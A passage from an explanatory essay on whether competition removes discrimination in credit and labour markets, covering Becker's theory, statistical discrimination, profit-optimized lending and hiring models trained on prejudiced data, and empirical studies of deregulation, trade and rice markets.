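# Why competition may not remove discrimination learned by profit-seeking models

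## Two explanations of discrimination, and how a profit-seeking model decides

Economists define discrimination as the unequal treatment of otherwise identical people from different social groups. Researchers have found it in markets for jobs, housing, credit and consumer goods, and its survival there is a puzzle because the firms in those markets compete. If a bank turns away reliable borrowers because of their race, a rival can earn the profit it gave up by lending to them, so competition should remove discrimination that wastes money. But if race helps the bank predict who will repay, discrimination can be profitable. Rivals then have a reason to copy it, and a bank that abstains on principle earns less than they do.

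In 1957, the economist Gary Becker used a model of prejudiced employers to analyse discrimination that lowers profit. In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed discrimination that raises it. All three had human decision-makers in mind. Software now makes many of the same decisions, such as approving loans, setting interest rates and screening job applicants, and it is often designed explicitly to raise its owner's profit. Whether competition among the owners would remove unequal treatment from these systems depends on what causes it. Most of the evidence comes from US credit and labour markets, which have features that markets elsewhere may lack, such as government-backed insurance for most mortgages.

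### Dislike, prediction and mistaken prediction

Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike, even though this lowers one's profit. For example, a loan officer might expect an applicant to repay but refuse her because he does not want to deal with people of her religion.

Statistical discrimination means using group membership, or something that correlates with it, to predict a trait that the decision-maker cannot see directly. It can be accurate or inaccurate. It is accurate when, for example, a lender charges members of a group more because they do default more often and he has no better way to tell good risks from bad. It is inaccurate when he charges them more because of a mistaken belief or estimate that they default more often. Accuracy refers only to the group average, so a reliable borrower in a riskier group pays more even when the lender has the group's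 default rate exactly right.

*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) is the report of a workshop held by the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research. According to the report, statistical discrimination, which is based on prediction, may fade once the decision-maker has better information about the individual, but better information does not help an applicant whom the lender dislikes.

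Economists have paid much less attention to discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs than to the other two kinds. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Researchers discussed whether dislike or belief explained their findings in 65 of the papers, raised the possibility that the beliefs were wrong in only 11, and tested for it in 7.

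The omission can lead to the wrong diagnosis, as an experiment by the same team shows. Some participants, the "workers", answered a set of questions. Others, the "employers", saw profiles of 20 workers that listed country, gender and age among other details, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well on the task. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were correct would conclude that they disliked Americans. But Bohren and colleagues had also asked the employers what they believed, and found that they expected Americans to do much worse. Those mistaken expectations accounted for most of the gap, and any remaining bias was, if anything, against the Indian workers. When the employers then received the true averages, they adjusted their offers in line with them. The employers were recruits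 hiring for a quiz, so the experiment shows that researchers can confuse error with prejudice, but not how often they have done so in real labour markets.

### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers divide the subject differently, into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using for certain decisions. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) lists gender, age, citizenship and racial origin as examples in credit. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group without adequate justification. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute.

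The legal categories of discrimination do not match the economic ones. A lender who prices by race because race predicts default engages in disparate treatment, though he may bear no ill will. If he prices by postcode instead, his policy is neutral on its face, and any complaint has to concern its impact. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give the example of an employer who hires half of the men who apply and a tenth of the women. A gap that large could lead to a claim of disparate impact, which would depend largely on whether the employer's criteria reasonably measure job performance.

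### Predicting, then choosing an offer

A profit-optimized model predicts an outcome such as default, then chooses the offer or price with the highest expected profit. Unequal treatment can enter at either step.

In the prediction step, the lender uses past loans with known outcomes to find a function that turns the information on an application (income, credit score, loan size) into a probability of default. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2018), a study of US mortgages, describes this task as picking the function with the smallest average squared error from all those the lender's statistical method can represent. Linear regression limits the choice to straight-line relationships. Decision trees and other machine-learning methods allow far more kinds of relationships, including combinations of permitted inputs that stand in for race when the lender has left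 race out.

The decision step turns the probability into an action. In the simplest case, the interest rate is fixed and the lender can only accept or refuse. Let c be the lender's cost of funds, the rate it pays on the money it lends, and r the rate it charges. Each dollar lent earns r − c if the borrower repays and loses 1 + c if the borrower defaults and pays nothing. A refusal earns nothing. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give a general formula for the best cut-off when each outcome has a known value to the decision-maker. With these loan values, the formula reduces to lending if the probability of repayment is at least (1 + c)/(1 + r).

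With c at 3% and r at 10%, the rule admits applicants whose default probability is at most 6.4%. If r rises to 15%, the limit rises to 10.4%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default is therefore refused when r is 10% and gets a loan when r is 15%, though the prediction about her is the same. The rule relies on well-calibrated predictions, meaning that predicted and actual default rates agree, so that one in ten of the people the model scores at 10% risk defaults.

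Real lenders work in much this way, but they also choose the price. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines a US online lending platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. The lender first predicts what share of the principal it will fail to collect. It then sets the price to reach a target return, which rises with that share. Riskier borrowers therefore pay enough to cover their expected losses plus a premium.

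Distaste for a group plays no part in this procedure, because the model's only objective is expected profit. Bohren and colleagues represent taste as a higher bar for one group at the same expected performance, whereas a rule that maximizes profit sets the same bar for everyone. However, a lender can write a preference into the objective by hand, or train the model on the wrong target. A system trained to predict which applicants past loan officers approved, instead of which borrowers repaid, will reproduce those officers' dislikes. Apart from such cases, unequal treatment by a model that predicts default has to come from its predictions, accurate or not, or from something in the pricing other than risk. The absence of ill will may matter little to the people affected. As Patty and Penn point out, outcomes that arise without animus can do as much harm as those that arise from it.

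### The break-even rate

The rest of the analysis needs a worked example, and a one-period loan of one dollar will do. With probability p the borrower defaults and the lender recovers nothing. With probability 1 − p the borrower repays 1 + r. The lender has to pay back 1 + c to whoever supplied the money. It expects neither profit nor loss when (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + c, and solving for r gives the break-even rate:

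r = (1 + c)/(1 − p) − 1

With c = 3%, the break-even rate is 8.42% for a borrower with a 5% probability of default and 14.44% for one with a 10% probability. The five extra points of risk raise the break-even rate by a little over six points because only the borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who do not. *Assignment 4*, a problem set for an MIT OpenCourseWare course on consumer credit, uses the same logic with free funding and a 20% chance of default, which gives a rate of 25%.

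Fuster and colleagues use a fuller version in which lenders recover part of the loan after a default, since a mortgage is backed by a house. If the lender in the example got back half of each dollar, the two break-even rates would fall to 5.79% and 8.89%, and the gap between them would shrink by about half. In their version, the default probability also rises with the interest rate, since a more expensive loan is harder to repay. Raising the rate can therefore reduce the lender's expected receipts, and the simple formula leaves this out. If one more point of interest adds one point to the default risk of the borrower who pays 14.44% and defaults with probability 10%, the lender's expected receipts fall from $1.030 to $1.027 per dollar lent. For some applicants no rate breaks even, and the lender turns them down however much they would be willing to pay.

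The example also shows why it is hard to tell from the prices what causes unequal treatment. Suppose a lender charges group A 8.42% and group B 14.44%, and members of group A default 5% of the time.

| Why group B pays 14.44% | Group B's true default rate | Lender's estimate | Lender's expected profit per dollar lent to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | 10% | 10% | 0 |
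| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | 5% | 10% | 5.7 cents, though the lender expects 0 |
| Taste-based discrimination | 5% | 5% | 5.7 cents, which the lender demands for dealing with the group |

An outsider who sees only the interest rates cannot tell these lenders apart. Repayment records help to identify the lender who predicts accurately, but they do not distinguish a lender who is mistaken about group B from one who dislikes it, since both earn the same surplus on the group. Bohren and colleagues prove the corresponding result for hiring, where many combinations of beliefs and preferences lead to identical decisions. The last column also shows why competition might help. If group B's true default rate is 5%, a rival who knows this and does not dislike the group can lend at 12%, or even 9%, and still make money. If the true default rate is 10%, any rival who charges less than 14.44%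 loses money.

### What competition has to include

That argument about rivals relies on several conditions that are often lumped together as "competition". New firms must be free to enter, because the existing ones may all share the same prejudice or faulty estimate. Rivals must be able to undercut the current lender, which requires funds at a similar cost and enough information about the applicant to see that she is a better risk than her current rate implies. Customers must also compare offers, because a lender can't win business with a cheaper loan that nobody notices.

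In the model that Fuster and colleagues use, two lenders are enough to drive rates down to break-even if the other conditions hold. The lenders see the same information, have the same cost of funds and quote rates at the same time, and the borrower takes the lower rate. If either lender quoted more than the lowest break-even rate, the other could quote slightly less and win the loan at a profit, so both end up at break-even. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it is a useful benchmark that rests on demanding assumptions.

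A model that maximizes profit charges more when customers do not compare offers. The expected profit on an offer is the margin on the loan multiplied by the chance that the borrower accepts. Under Bertrand competition, that chance drops to zero as soon as the rate exceeds the rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that the borrower with p = 5% has seen no other offer, and that each point above 8.42% makes her 5 percentage points less likely to accept. The most profitable offer is then 18.42%. Half of such borrowers decline, and the lender makes an average of 9.5 cents per dollar lent to the others. The borrower's rate has more than doubled because she has no other offer to compare, while the software, its prediction and its goal of maximizing profit are unchanged.

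Evidence suggests that some credit markets look more like this than like the benchmark. On US credit cards, profit per dollar of debt generally rises with the borrower's risk of bankruptcy. *Market Power in Credit Markets* (Galenianos, Law and Nosal, 2021) shows that neither perfect competition nor a constant markup over cost can produce this pattern. In the paper's model, households search for a lender, and a household whose search fails gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a lender who knows that it failed. The rate then depends on what the household could get elsewhere as well as on its default risk. The finding concerns unsecured borrowing and may not carry over to mortgages, where the house secures the debt. Where it does hold, two borrowers with the same p can pay different rates even though the lender dislikes neither and has estimated both risks correctly.

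## How competition is supposed to remove prejudice

Becker's theory covers the remaining case, in which a lender or employer does dislike a group. He developed it for wages, but the same reasoning applies to loans, with one difference that affects which firms survive.

### Becker's employer

Becker assumed a competitive market, black and white workers who are equally productive, and white employers who differ in how prejudiced they are. Charles and Guryan (2007) summarize his model in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*. An employer's satisfaction is his profit minus an amount d for every black worker he employs. This d, the discrimination coefficient, is his distaste expressed in money. If black workers earn w_b an hour, he behaves as if they cost w_b + d, and he hires one only when the worker's output is worth at least that much. If white workers earn w_w, he hires only white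 workers when w_w is less than w_b + d, and only black workers when w_w is more.

Suppose ten firms need 100 workers each, the white wage is $20 an hour, and the owners' coefficients run from $0 to $9 in steps of a dollar. If 300 of the 1,000 workers are black, they end up in the three least prejudiced firms, where employers mind them least. The owner of the third firm has a coefficient of $2 and will hire them only if they earn at least $2 less than white workers. The smallest gap that finds work for everyone is therefore $2, and black workers earn $18 at all three firms, including the one whose owner has no prejudice at all. The third owner is the marginal discriminator, the most prejudiced employer whom the market still needs to hire black workers. His coefficient sets the wage gap:

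w_w − w_b = d of the marginal discriminator

The average level of prejudice has no direct effect on the gap. If the most prejudiced owner's coefficient rose from $9 to $90, wages would not change, because he hires no black workers in either case. If there were 400 black workers instead of 300, they could not all find jobs unless the fourth owner hired some of them, and the gap would widen to $3. If the three least prejudiced owners all had a coefficient of zero, the gap would disappear even though the other seven still refused to hire black workers.

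Prejudice also costs employers money. The unprejudiced firm pays $200 an hour less for its 100 workers than a firm with an all-white workforce. Becker concluded in *The Economics of Discrimination* that a group that discriminates lowers its own real income as well as the minority's.

### Entry by unprejudiced firms

In the early 1970s Arrow argued that, in the long run, that cost difference lets firms with lower costs expand and attract investors, because they earn more from the same output. The Open University's *Economics explains discrimination in the labour market* adds that the extra output pushes product prices down until firms with high wage bills cannot cover their costs.

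Reynolds (1973), in *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, gives a version of the argument in which white workers earn $3 an hour and equally productive black workers earn $2. An owner who insists on white workers gives up more than $1 of profit for each hour of labour he buys, because he would also have produced more with cheaper labour. If every existing owner refuses that profit, someone else can buy one of the firms or start a new one. Each newcomer adds to the demand for black workers, and this continues until the two wages are equal. Cain (1984), in *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, quotes Arrow's verdict that Becker's model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

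This result requires very few unprejudiced employers if firms can grow without their unit costs rising. Cain observes that, in the limit, one for each product and market would be enough. That employer could be a black owner or a white owner who does not share the prejudice. It could also be a group of distant investors who never meet the workforce, provided they found unprejudiced managers.

Becker was less sure that competition would remove discrimination. Cain cites a 1968 encyclopedia article in which Becker wrote that discrimination persisted, and at times flourished, in competitive economies. Becker doubted that firms can usually expand at constant cost. For example, skilled entrepreneurs may be scarce, and there is a limit to how large a firm a tolerant one can run. Charles and Guryan nonetheless count Becker among those who first raised the long-run objection, so economists do not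 agree on how far he accepted it.

In the loan version, both groups default 5% of the time and funds cost 3%, so the break-even rate for both is again 8.42%. A prejudiced lender charges group A 8.42% and group B 10.42%. If group B has no other lender, he earns $1.90 per $100 lent to it, which he regards as compensation for dealing with the group. An unprejudiced rival can lend to group B at 9% and earn $0.55 per $100, since 0.95 × 109 − 103 = 0.55. Another can offer 8.6% and still earn $0.17, so competition pushes group B's rate down towards 8.42%.

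These rivals do not drive the prejudiced lender out of business. He pays no more for his funds than they do and still breaks even on group A, whereas Becker's prejudiced employer had to pay extra for his white workforce. The rivals only remove his influence over group B's rate. The wage version has much the same result because, as Reynolds points out, an employer can hire only white workers at no extra cost once wages are equal. Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, would not call such a market discriminatory, since the prejudiced firms' refusals leave the group no worse off. That is true only if there are enough other firms and applicants can look for them without spending time or money.

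### Where the argument fails

A more tolerant owner can replace a prejudiced one, but this does not help when the prejudice belongs to the customers. If they will pay less for service from a black salesperson, she brings in less money, and even an unprejudiced employer who wants profit has a reason to pay her less. Equally able workers are then not worth the same to the firm, as the argument for competition assumes. Cain expects the effect on wages to be small, because most production involves no contact with customers and black workers could move into those jobs at the same pay. The result would be segregated occupations with equal wages, which would do little for someone whose skill is selling. A hiring model trained on sales figures would also treat the customers' dislike as lack of ability, and optimizing it for profit would not correct the error.

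A firm may act only on its own idea of what customers like. The Open University reprints a 1996 *Economist* report about an advertisement that showed workers at Ford's Dagenham plant in England. In the Polish version, white faces replaced those of five black and brown employees. Ford explained that Poles were not used to seeing non-white faces.

Prejudice among co-workers raises a firm's costs instead of lowering its sales. In Reynolds's example, white workers demand an extra $1 an hour to work alongside black workers. This makes mixed firms more expensive to run than all-white or all-black firms, so the workforce separates and wages stay equal. Arrow (1971) reached the same two results in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, using a model in which employers trade off wages against the proportion of white workers. He noted that economists observe segregation but not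 equal wages.

A wage gap appears when firms cannot segregate cheaply, and Cain gives two reasons why they might not be able to. An established firm has already paid to recruit and train its white workers, so replacing them all at once wastes that money. A firm may also need skilled and unskilled workers together. If nearly all the skilled workers are white and demand a premium for working in a mixed firm, unskilled black workers have to accept lower pay to offset it. Cain thinks this second gap would close as black workers acquired the skills, since they could then earn more by working with other black workers, but he concedes it could take a long time.

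The argument depends most on the assumption of free entry. Suppose unprejudiced lenders can raise only enough money to serve half of group B. The other half still has to borrow at 10.42%. The unprejudiced lenders then have no reason to offer 9%, because they can lend all their money at 10.41% and earn almost $1.90 per $100. The prejudiced lender is again the marginal discriminator, and unprejudiced lenders collect the same markup he does.

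Even a monopolist can come under pressure to stop discriminating. Cain reports an argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel that a prejudiced monopolist gives up profit, so investors have a reason to buy the firm and end the discrimination. The argument fails for regulated companies with capped profits and for non-profit organisations, because no buyer could keep the gain. Reynolds adds that employers who must pay more than the market wage, because of a union contract or a minimum wage law, have more applicants than jobs and so can choose among them by race at no cost. He doubts that such employers can hold down a group's wages across the market as long as some profit-seeking firms hire people with the same skills.

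An owner may also keep his firm and accept lower profits because of his prejudice. The long-run argument assumes that he will sell, because a buyer without the prejudice could earn more from the firm and would offer him a good price. But Charles and Guryan point out that after selling he would need a job, and he might find himself working beside black colleagues. The standard argument treats his prejudice as if it disappeared when he became an employee. If he remains prejudiced, he compares the profit he forgoes as an owner with the distaste he would feel as a worker. Suppose his all-white workforce costs him an extra $200 a week, he would pay $30 a week to avoid each black colleague, and any job he could get would give him ten. Avoiding those colleagues is worth $300 a week to him, so he keeps the firm. He is certain to sell only if he can count on finding an all-white workplace. Even if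 he stays, whether black workers go on earning less also depends on how far unprejudiced firms can expand to hire them.

Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, modelled discrimination as favouritism towards white workers instead of dislike of black ones. In this model, firms that practise nepotism and firms with no racial preference both survive in the long run, and so does the wage gap. A loan example shows why rivals cannot remove it. A lender who enjoys doing business with group A might offer it 7.42%, a point below break-even, and lose $0.95 per $100. Group B borrows elsewhere at the break-even rate of 8.42%, so no rival can profit by undercutting. Becker's long-run argument fails here because it assumes that every gap leaves somebody paying more than cost.

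Cain accepts Goldberg's logic but considers the argument unrealistic. An employer might pay a bonus to a few nephews, but white workers were about 85% of the US labour force when Cain wrote, and it is less realistic to expect employers to pay one to so many people. The generous lender has the same problem, since everyone in group A would want his loans.

The last exception drops the assumption that people can find tolerant firms without effort. In *Discrimination in an Equilibrium Search Model* (Black, 1995), workers have to search for jobs. Only unprejudiced firms hire minority workers, yet those workers earn less than others whenever any employer in the market is prejudiced. A minority worker who turns down a poor offer faces a longer search for another, because some firms will not hire her. Unprejudiced employers can therefore pay her less and still hire her. According to Charles and Guryan,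 prejudiced firms survive in Black's model because it assumes that entrepreneurial skill is scarce, so their owners can cover the cost of prejudice with what that skill earns.

Something similar happens in credit markets. When some lenders refuse to lend to group B, its members have fewer offers to compare, so even an unprejudiced lender using a profit-optimized model will charge them more. This can happen without information about race if the model can detect that a borrower has few alternatives.

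Lang and Lehmann reviewed search models of the US labour market and concluded that prejudice combined with search can produce racial gaps in wages and in the length of unemployment, even where strong prejudice is uncommon. No model they examined explained why black workers have a higher unemployment rate. Murali and Yang (2025), in *Macroeconomics of Racial Disparities*, have since built one in which prejudiced hiring accounts for 57% of the racial gap in unemployment and 48% of the gap in average wages. Those shares depend on how the model assumes workers and firms meet.

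### A test across US states

Charles and Guryan were the first to test Becker's predictions about the marginal discriminator directly, half a century after his book. They measured prejudice using the General Social Survey, which asked white adults between 1972 and 2004 whether they would vote for a black president, for example, or support a law against interracial marriage. They combined the answers into an index, leaving out questions on government policy because people can oppose public spending without disliking anyone. They included white people in general, not just employers, reasoning that anyone might become an employer and would bring their attitudes with them.

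They used the share of black people in each state's workforce to locate the marginal discriminator. If 10% of workers are black and firms are of equal size, black workers work at the least prejudiced tenth of firms, so the person at the 10th percentile of prejudice sets the wage gap.

Charles and Guryan used wage records of full-time male workers from 1977 to 2002 to estimate the wage gap between black and white men in each state, after allowing for education, potential work experience and national trends. The gap averaged about 12%. They then examined whether the gaps in 45 states varied with the different measures of prejudice. Average prejudice on its own had no statistically significant relationship with the gap, but the estimated prejudice of the marginal discriminator had a strong one. Where that measure was one standard deviation higher, black men's relative wages were about 3% lower,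 nearly a quarter of the average gap.

The other predictions also held. Prejudice at the 10th percentile mattered, but prejudice at the median and the 90th percentile did not. At a given level of prejudice, states with a larger black share of the population had wider gaps. This last result favours Becker's model over Black's, which implies that minority wages rise with the minority's share of the labour market.

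Public welfare spending also supports the idea that the market itself produces this pattern. Charles and Guryan found that this spending per black resident, which voters influence and employers do not, was lower in states where prejudice at the 90th percentile was higher. It had no significant relationship with prejudice at the 10th percentile or the median. Highly prejudiced people can affect a vote, but in Becker's labour market black workers avoid them.

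Other differences between states could still explain the wage results. Prejudiced states may have given black children worse schools, which would lower their wages later without any prejudice by employers. The pattern held when Charles and Guryan controlled for the gap in school test scores and, for the southern states, the relative number of pupils per teacher. But they had no source of variation in prejudice that was unrelated to a state's other characteristics, and they advise caution in reading the estimates as causal.

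The published version of *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008) attributes one-quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice. The other three-quarters would have to come from differences in skill, statistical discrimination or other causes. *Minding the Racial Wage Gap*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Guryan worked, translates the paper's estimates into lifetime earnings. An 18-year-old black man would lose about $34,000 by working in Florida instead of Massachusetts, and about $115,000 by working in Mississippi instead of Wisconsin.

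The wage records cover the period from twenty to forty-five years after Becker's book, and they still show the pattern that his short-run model predicts. Competition may have been working slowly, or one of the obstacles above may have blocked it. Comparing states cannot show which explanation is right. Markets where competition increased provide more direct evidence.

### Prejudice in the training data

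A profit-optimized model has no discrimination coefficient, but it produces the effects of one if its labels, the recorded answers it learns to predict, are a prejudiced person's past decisions. Firms have ordinary reasons to use such labels. They know whom they hired, but they learn how good a worker is only after hiring her, and they never learn how good the people they rejected would have been. This gap in the records is called the selective labels problem.

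In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, Jin (2022) proves that whether a model that predicts performance earns more than one that copies old decisions depends on how prejudiced those decisions were. In his set-up, a manager judges applicants from a disadvantaged group by their written record and by an interview that is not recorded in the data. A firm then uses the manager's files to build one of two models, neither of which uses interview information. The outcome model estimates the chance that an applicant is qualified, using only data on the people the manager hired. The copying model estimates the chance that the manager would have hired the applicant, and the firm treats this as the chance that the applicant is qualified.

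This example of the mechanism uses made-up applicants and the payoffs from Jin's simulations. A firm gains 5 from hiring a qualified applicant and loses 6 from hiring an unqualified one, so hiring is profitable when the applicant's chance of being qualified exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. Of 100 applicants with identical written records, 20 interview superbly (19 qualified), 40 interview well (24 qualified), and 40 interview badly (8 qualified), for a total of 51 qualified applicants. Because the records are identical, each model gives all 100 the same score, and the firm hires either everyone or no one.

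| Past manager | Hires | Outcome model's score | Profit with outcome model | Copying model's score | Profit with copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the group | All 100 | 51% | 0 | 100% | −39 |
| Even-handed | The best 60 | 72% | −39 | 60% | −39 |
| Prejudiced | The best 20 | 95% | −39 | 20% | 0 |

The prejudiced manager hired only outstanding people, so the outcome model is trained on a group that almost never fails, and it overrates everyone with the same written record as those hires. Econometricians call this bias reversal. The copying model avoids the resulting loss by hiring nobody, although 51 of the applicants were qualified. Jin shows that the pattern is general if hiring from the group at random would lose money and some technical conditions are met. Copying then earns more than predicting outcomes when past prejudice is above a single threshold, and less when it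 is below.

The proof covers one firm without rivals, and Jin leaves competition between firms as an extension. But the example shows how a rival could profit. A firm that also interviewed the 100 applicants and hired the best 60 would earn 113, less the cost of the interviews, whichever manager had compiled the files. Inherited prejudice survives here because both models rely only on the data, which lack the information that would correct it.

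In lending, pursuing profit exposes prejudice if the firm's records show what it earned on each group. Suppose loan officers lent to group B but charged it 10.42%. A model trained on repayments finds that 5% of the group default and that the break-even rate is 8.42%, so it does not count the two-point markup as risk. A model trained to reproduce the officers' rates keeps the markup, and nobody would notice without comparing the returns on loans to the two groups, a comparison close to the outcome test that Becker later proposed. If the officers refused group B altogether, there are no repayments to learn from. To find out whether the officers were prejudiced or right, the lender would have to make some loans that its records give it no reason to make, and bear any losses.

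## What happened when markets became more competitive

The earliest tests of Becker's prediction compared industries at a single point in time, to see whether those with a few dominant firms paid women or black workers relatively less. The results were mixed, according to the review in *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014). These comparisons are also hard to interpret, because industries with a few dominant firms differ from others in their unions, technology and the skills they need. Later researchers looked for events that exposed a protected market to competition for reasons unrelated to discrimination, and measured the pay gap before and after.

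Most of these studies concern firms that earn more than they need to stay in business because they face little competition. Economists call the excess a rent, and an owner can spend part of it on higher pay for the employees he prefers. Competition shrinks the rent, leaving him less to spend this way.

### Pay inside US banks

Until the 1970s, only twelve US states let banks open branches freely throughout the state. Over the next 25 years the other states lifted their restrictions at different times. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, used these differences in timing to study how banks paid men and women. They measured how wages in banking changed relative to wages elsewhere in the same state, then compared states that had deregulated with states that had not.

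Comparing states shows that deregulation lowered wages in banking relative to the trend, as Sandra Black (1999) explains in a summary of the research, *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*. A before-and-after comparison could suggest the opposite, because average pay in banking rose from about $30,000 in 1976 to about $40,000 in 1996, after adjusting for inflation. Relative to the trend, men's wages fell by about 12% and women's by 3%. If women had earned 60 cents for each dollar that men earned, those changes would have raised the figure to 66 cents. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points, a tenth of its average level.

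The pay gap narrowed because men's wages fell more than women's. Black and Strahan conclude that banks had been sharing their rents with employees and giving men the larger part, which resembles Goldberg's favouritism more than Becker's dislike. Men may also have received more because they had more bargaining power, and the household survey behind the estimates does not record how anyone negotiated their pay. A general fall in demand for bank workers is a less likely cause, since banking's share of employment did not drop significantly.

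In US college sport, market power grew instead of shrinking when the Bowl Championship Series, a system for choosing the teams in the top college football games, strengthened an existing cartel. According to *Rent Sharing and Gender Discrimination in Collegiate Athletics*, a larger market share reduced the number of women relative to men among coaches. Colleges are mostly non-profits, though, and no investor can buy one to profit from ending discrimination.

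### New firms and the racial wage gap

Bank deregulation also affected competition outside banking. Loans became cheaper and banks got better at judging new businesses, so more people could start companies. This easier entry is close to the free entry that Becker's argument requires, and Levine and colleagues tested whether deregulation narrowed the wage gap between black and white men.

If prejudice was holding down black men's wages, new firms should have raised them most where prejudice was strongest. To measure prejudice, Levine and colleagues predicted how common interracial marriages would be in each state in 1970 from the characteristics of the state and its residents, and treated a shortfall as a sign of racial bias. They confirmed their results with Charles and Guryan's survey measures.

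In states where bias was above the median, deregulation eliminated about a third of the initial racial wage gap after five years, and black men's relative wages kept rising for years afterwards. In the other states, deregulation did not raise black men's relative wages, although it increased the number of new companies too. An economic boom that helped everyone would not produce this difference.

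Levine and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. Deregulation helped poor people in general, and black workers are more likely to be poor, but income inequality fell no faster in the high-bias states. Black men's working hours rose relative to white men's, which is evidence against the possibility that their average wage rose because low-paid black men stopped working. A remaining weakness is that high-bias states may have been changing in other ways, such as in the quality of the schools that younger black workers had attended. The survey records how much schooling people had but not its quality.

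### Competition from imports

Black and Brainerd (2004), in *Importing Equality*, studied import competition in US manufacturing between 1976 and 1993. They reasoned that industries with many competing firms should have had little costly discrimination left for imports to remove, so they compared the effect of imports in those industries with the effect in concentrated ones, where the four largest firms made at least 40% of sales in 1977. They measured the part of the gender wage gap that education, age and race did not explain.

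For each rise of 10 percentage points in imports as a share of domestic shipments, the gender wage gap fell by about 4 percentage points in concentrated industries and grew by about 3 points in competitive ones. Black and Brainerd attribute the growth to a separate effect of trade, which tends to lower the wages of less-skilled workers, who are disproportionately women. Comparing the two kinds of industry is meant to cancel out that effect. The difference between them is statistically significant, but the fall in concentrated industries is not significant on its own.

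The gender pay gap in manufacturing narrowed by roughly 14 percentage points over the whole period, and import pressure on concentrated industries accounts for about 3.4 of those points. The general effect of trade, however, was to widen the gap. Multiplying Black and Brainerd's estimate of that effect by the average rise in imports gives about 2.6 points, which cancels most of the 3.4-point narrowing. Trade may have reduced discrimination while doing little for women's relative pay.

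The estimates held after controlling for union membership and computer use. Black and Brainerd also found that women's share of managers rose more in concentrated industries that faced imports. But their surveys did not record how many years people had actually worked. If women in those industries gained experience faster than women elsewhere, the gap would have narrowed without any change in how employers treated them. The estimate for race was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

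Brazil opened its economy more abruptly. Between 1990 and 1995 the federal government cut import tariffs in every major sector, with the largest cuts where tariffs had been highest. Hirata and Soares (2019), in *Competition and the Racial Wage Gap*, used the fact that a region's exposure depended on the industries it already had. They estimated the wage advantage of white men over black and mixed-race men with similar education and age in 485 local labour markets, then compared its change between 1991 and 2000 with the cut in each region's average tariff. (Their white category includes the small Asian population.)

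In 1991 the wage gap averaged 12.3%. In a region with the average tariff cut of 9.7 percentage points, it fell by 2.3 points, or 18%, relative to a region with no cut. The effect was larger where more people worked in concentrated industries. Changes in the wage gap between 1980 and 1991 did not predict which regions would face bigger tariff cuts, so the cuts do not seem to have followed an existing trend.

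The national gap hardly moved over the decade. Hirata and Soares calculate that it would have widened by 1.9 points without the reform, although their method cannot detect effects that the whole country shared. About 40% of the estimated reduction came from changes in which sectors people worked in, and the rest from smaller gaps within sectors.

As in US banking, workers lost pay as the gap narrowed. Other research on the reform, reviewed by Hirata and Soares, found that wages fell permanently in the regions most exposed to imports. If high wages fell more than low ones, white men would have lost more on average even without discrimination. Hirata and Soares's estimate barely changed when they compared men with the same education and allowed for changes in pay at each level of schooling, but they do not rule out that a general narrowing of wage differences contributed.

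### Whether discriminating firms fail

Becker's argument also predicts that prejudiced firms will lose ground to others. Weber and Zulehner tested this on start-ups in *Competition And Gender Prejudice*, using records that link employers to their employees. They treated a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Start-ups with few women closed sooner, especially those with the lowest shares, and industry competition sped up their exit. Surviving firms that had started with few women hired more of them over time.

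A low share of women is an imperfect measure of prejudice, because founders who recruit through friends may hire few women, and choose workers poorly in general, without being prejudiced. Evidence on firms' growth is also weaker than evidence on their survival. Black and Brainerd describe a study by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002) of firms with market power. Those that employed more women earned higher profits, as the theory predicts, but the study found little evidence that discriminating firms grew more slowly. It covered only five years, which may have been too short to show a difference in growth.

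The sociologist Devah Pager used a more direct measure in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016). She started from a 2004 audit study in New York City, in which matched applicants who differed only in race or ethnicity applied for the same jobs. Six years later, the employers who had discriminated were less likely to still be in business. This is a correlation, and badly run firms may be more likely both to discriminate and to close. The audit also observed each employer only once, so some rejections that looked like discrimination will have been due to chance.

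### The rice buyers of Rajshahi

Unlike these studies, *Market Competition and Discrimination* (Siddique, Vlassopoulos and Zenou, 2020) reports an experiment in which the same product was priced for two groups. It took place in the Rajshahi district of north-western Bangladesh, where farmers from the Santal minority and the Bengali majority sell rice to professional buyers, nearly all of them Bengali.

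Local buyers travel to farmers' homes. A farmer who refuses an offer does not know when the next buyer will come, so each buyer has some power over the price. Wholesale buyers trade from storehouses in the city, many on the same street, so a farmer can walk next door to look for a better offer. When Siddique and colleagues asked buyers to rate the competition they faced from 0 to 10, wholesalers gave an average of 5.0 and local buyers 2.2.

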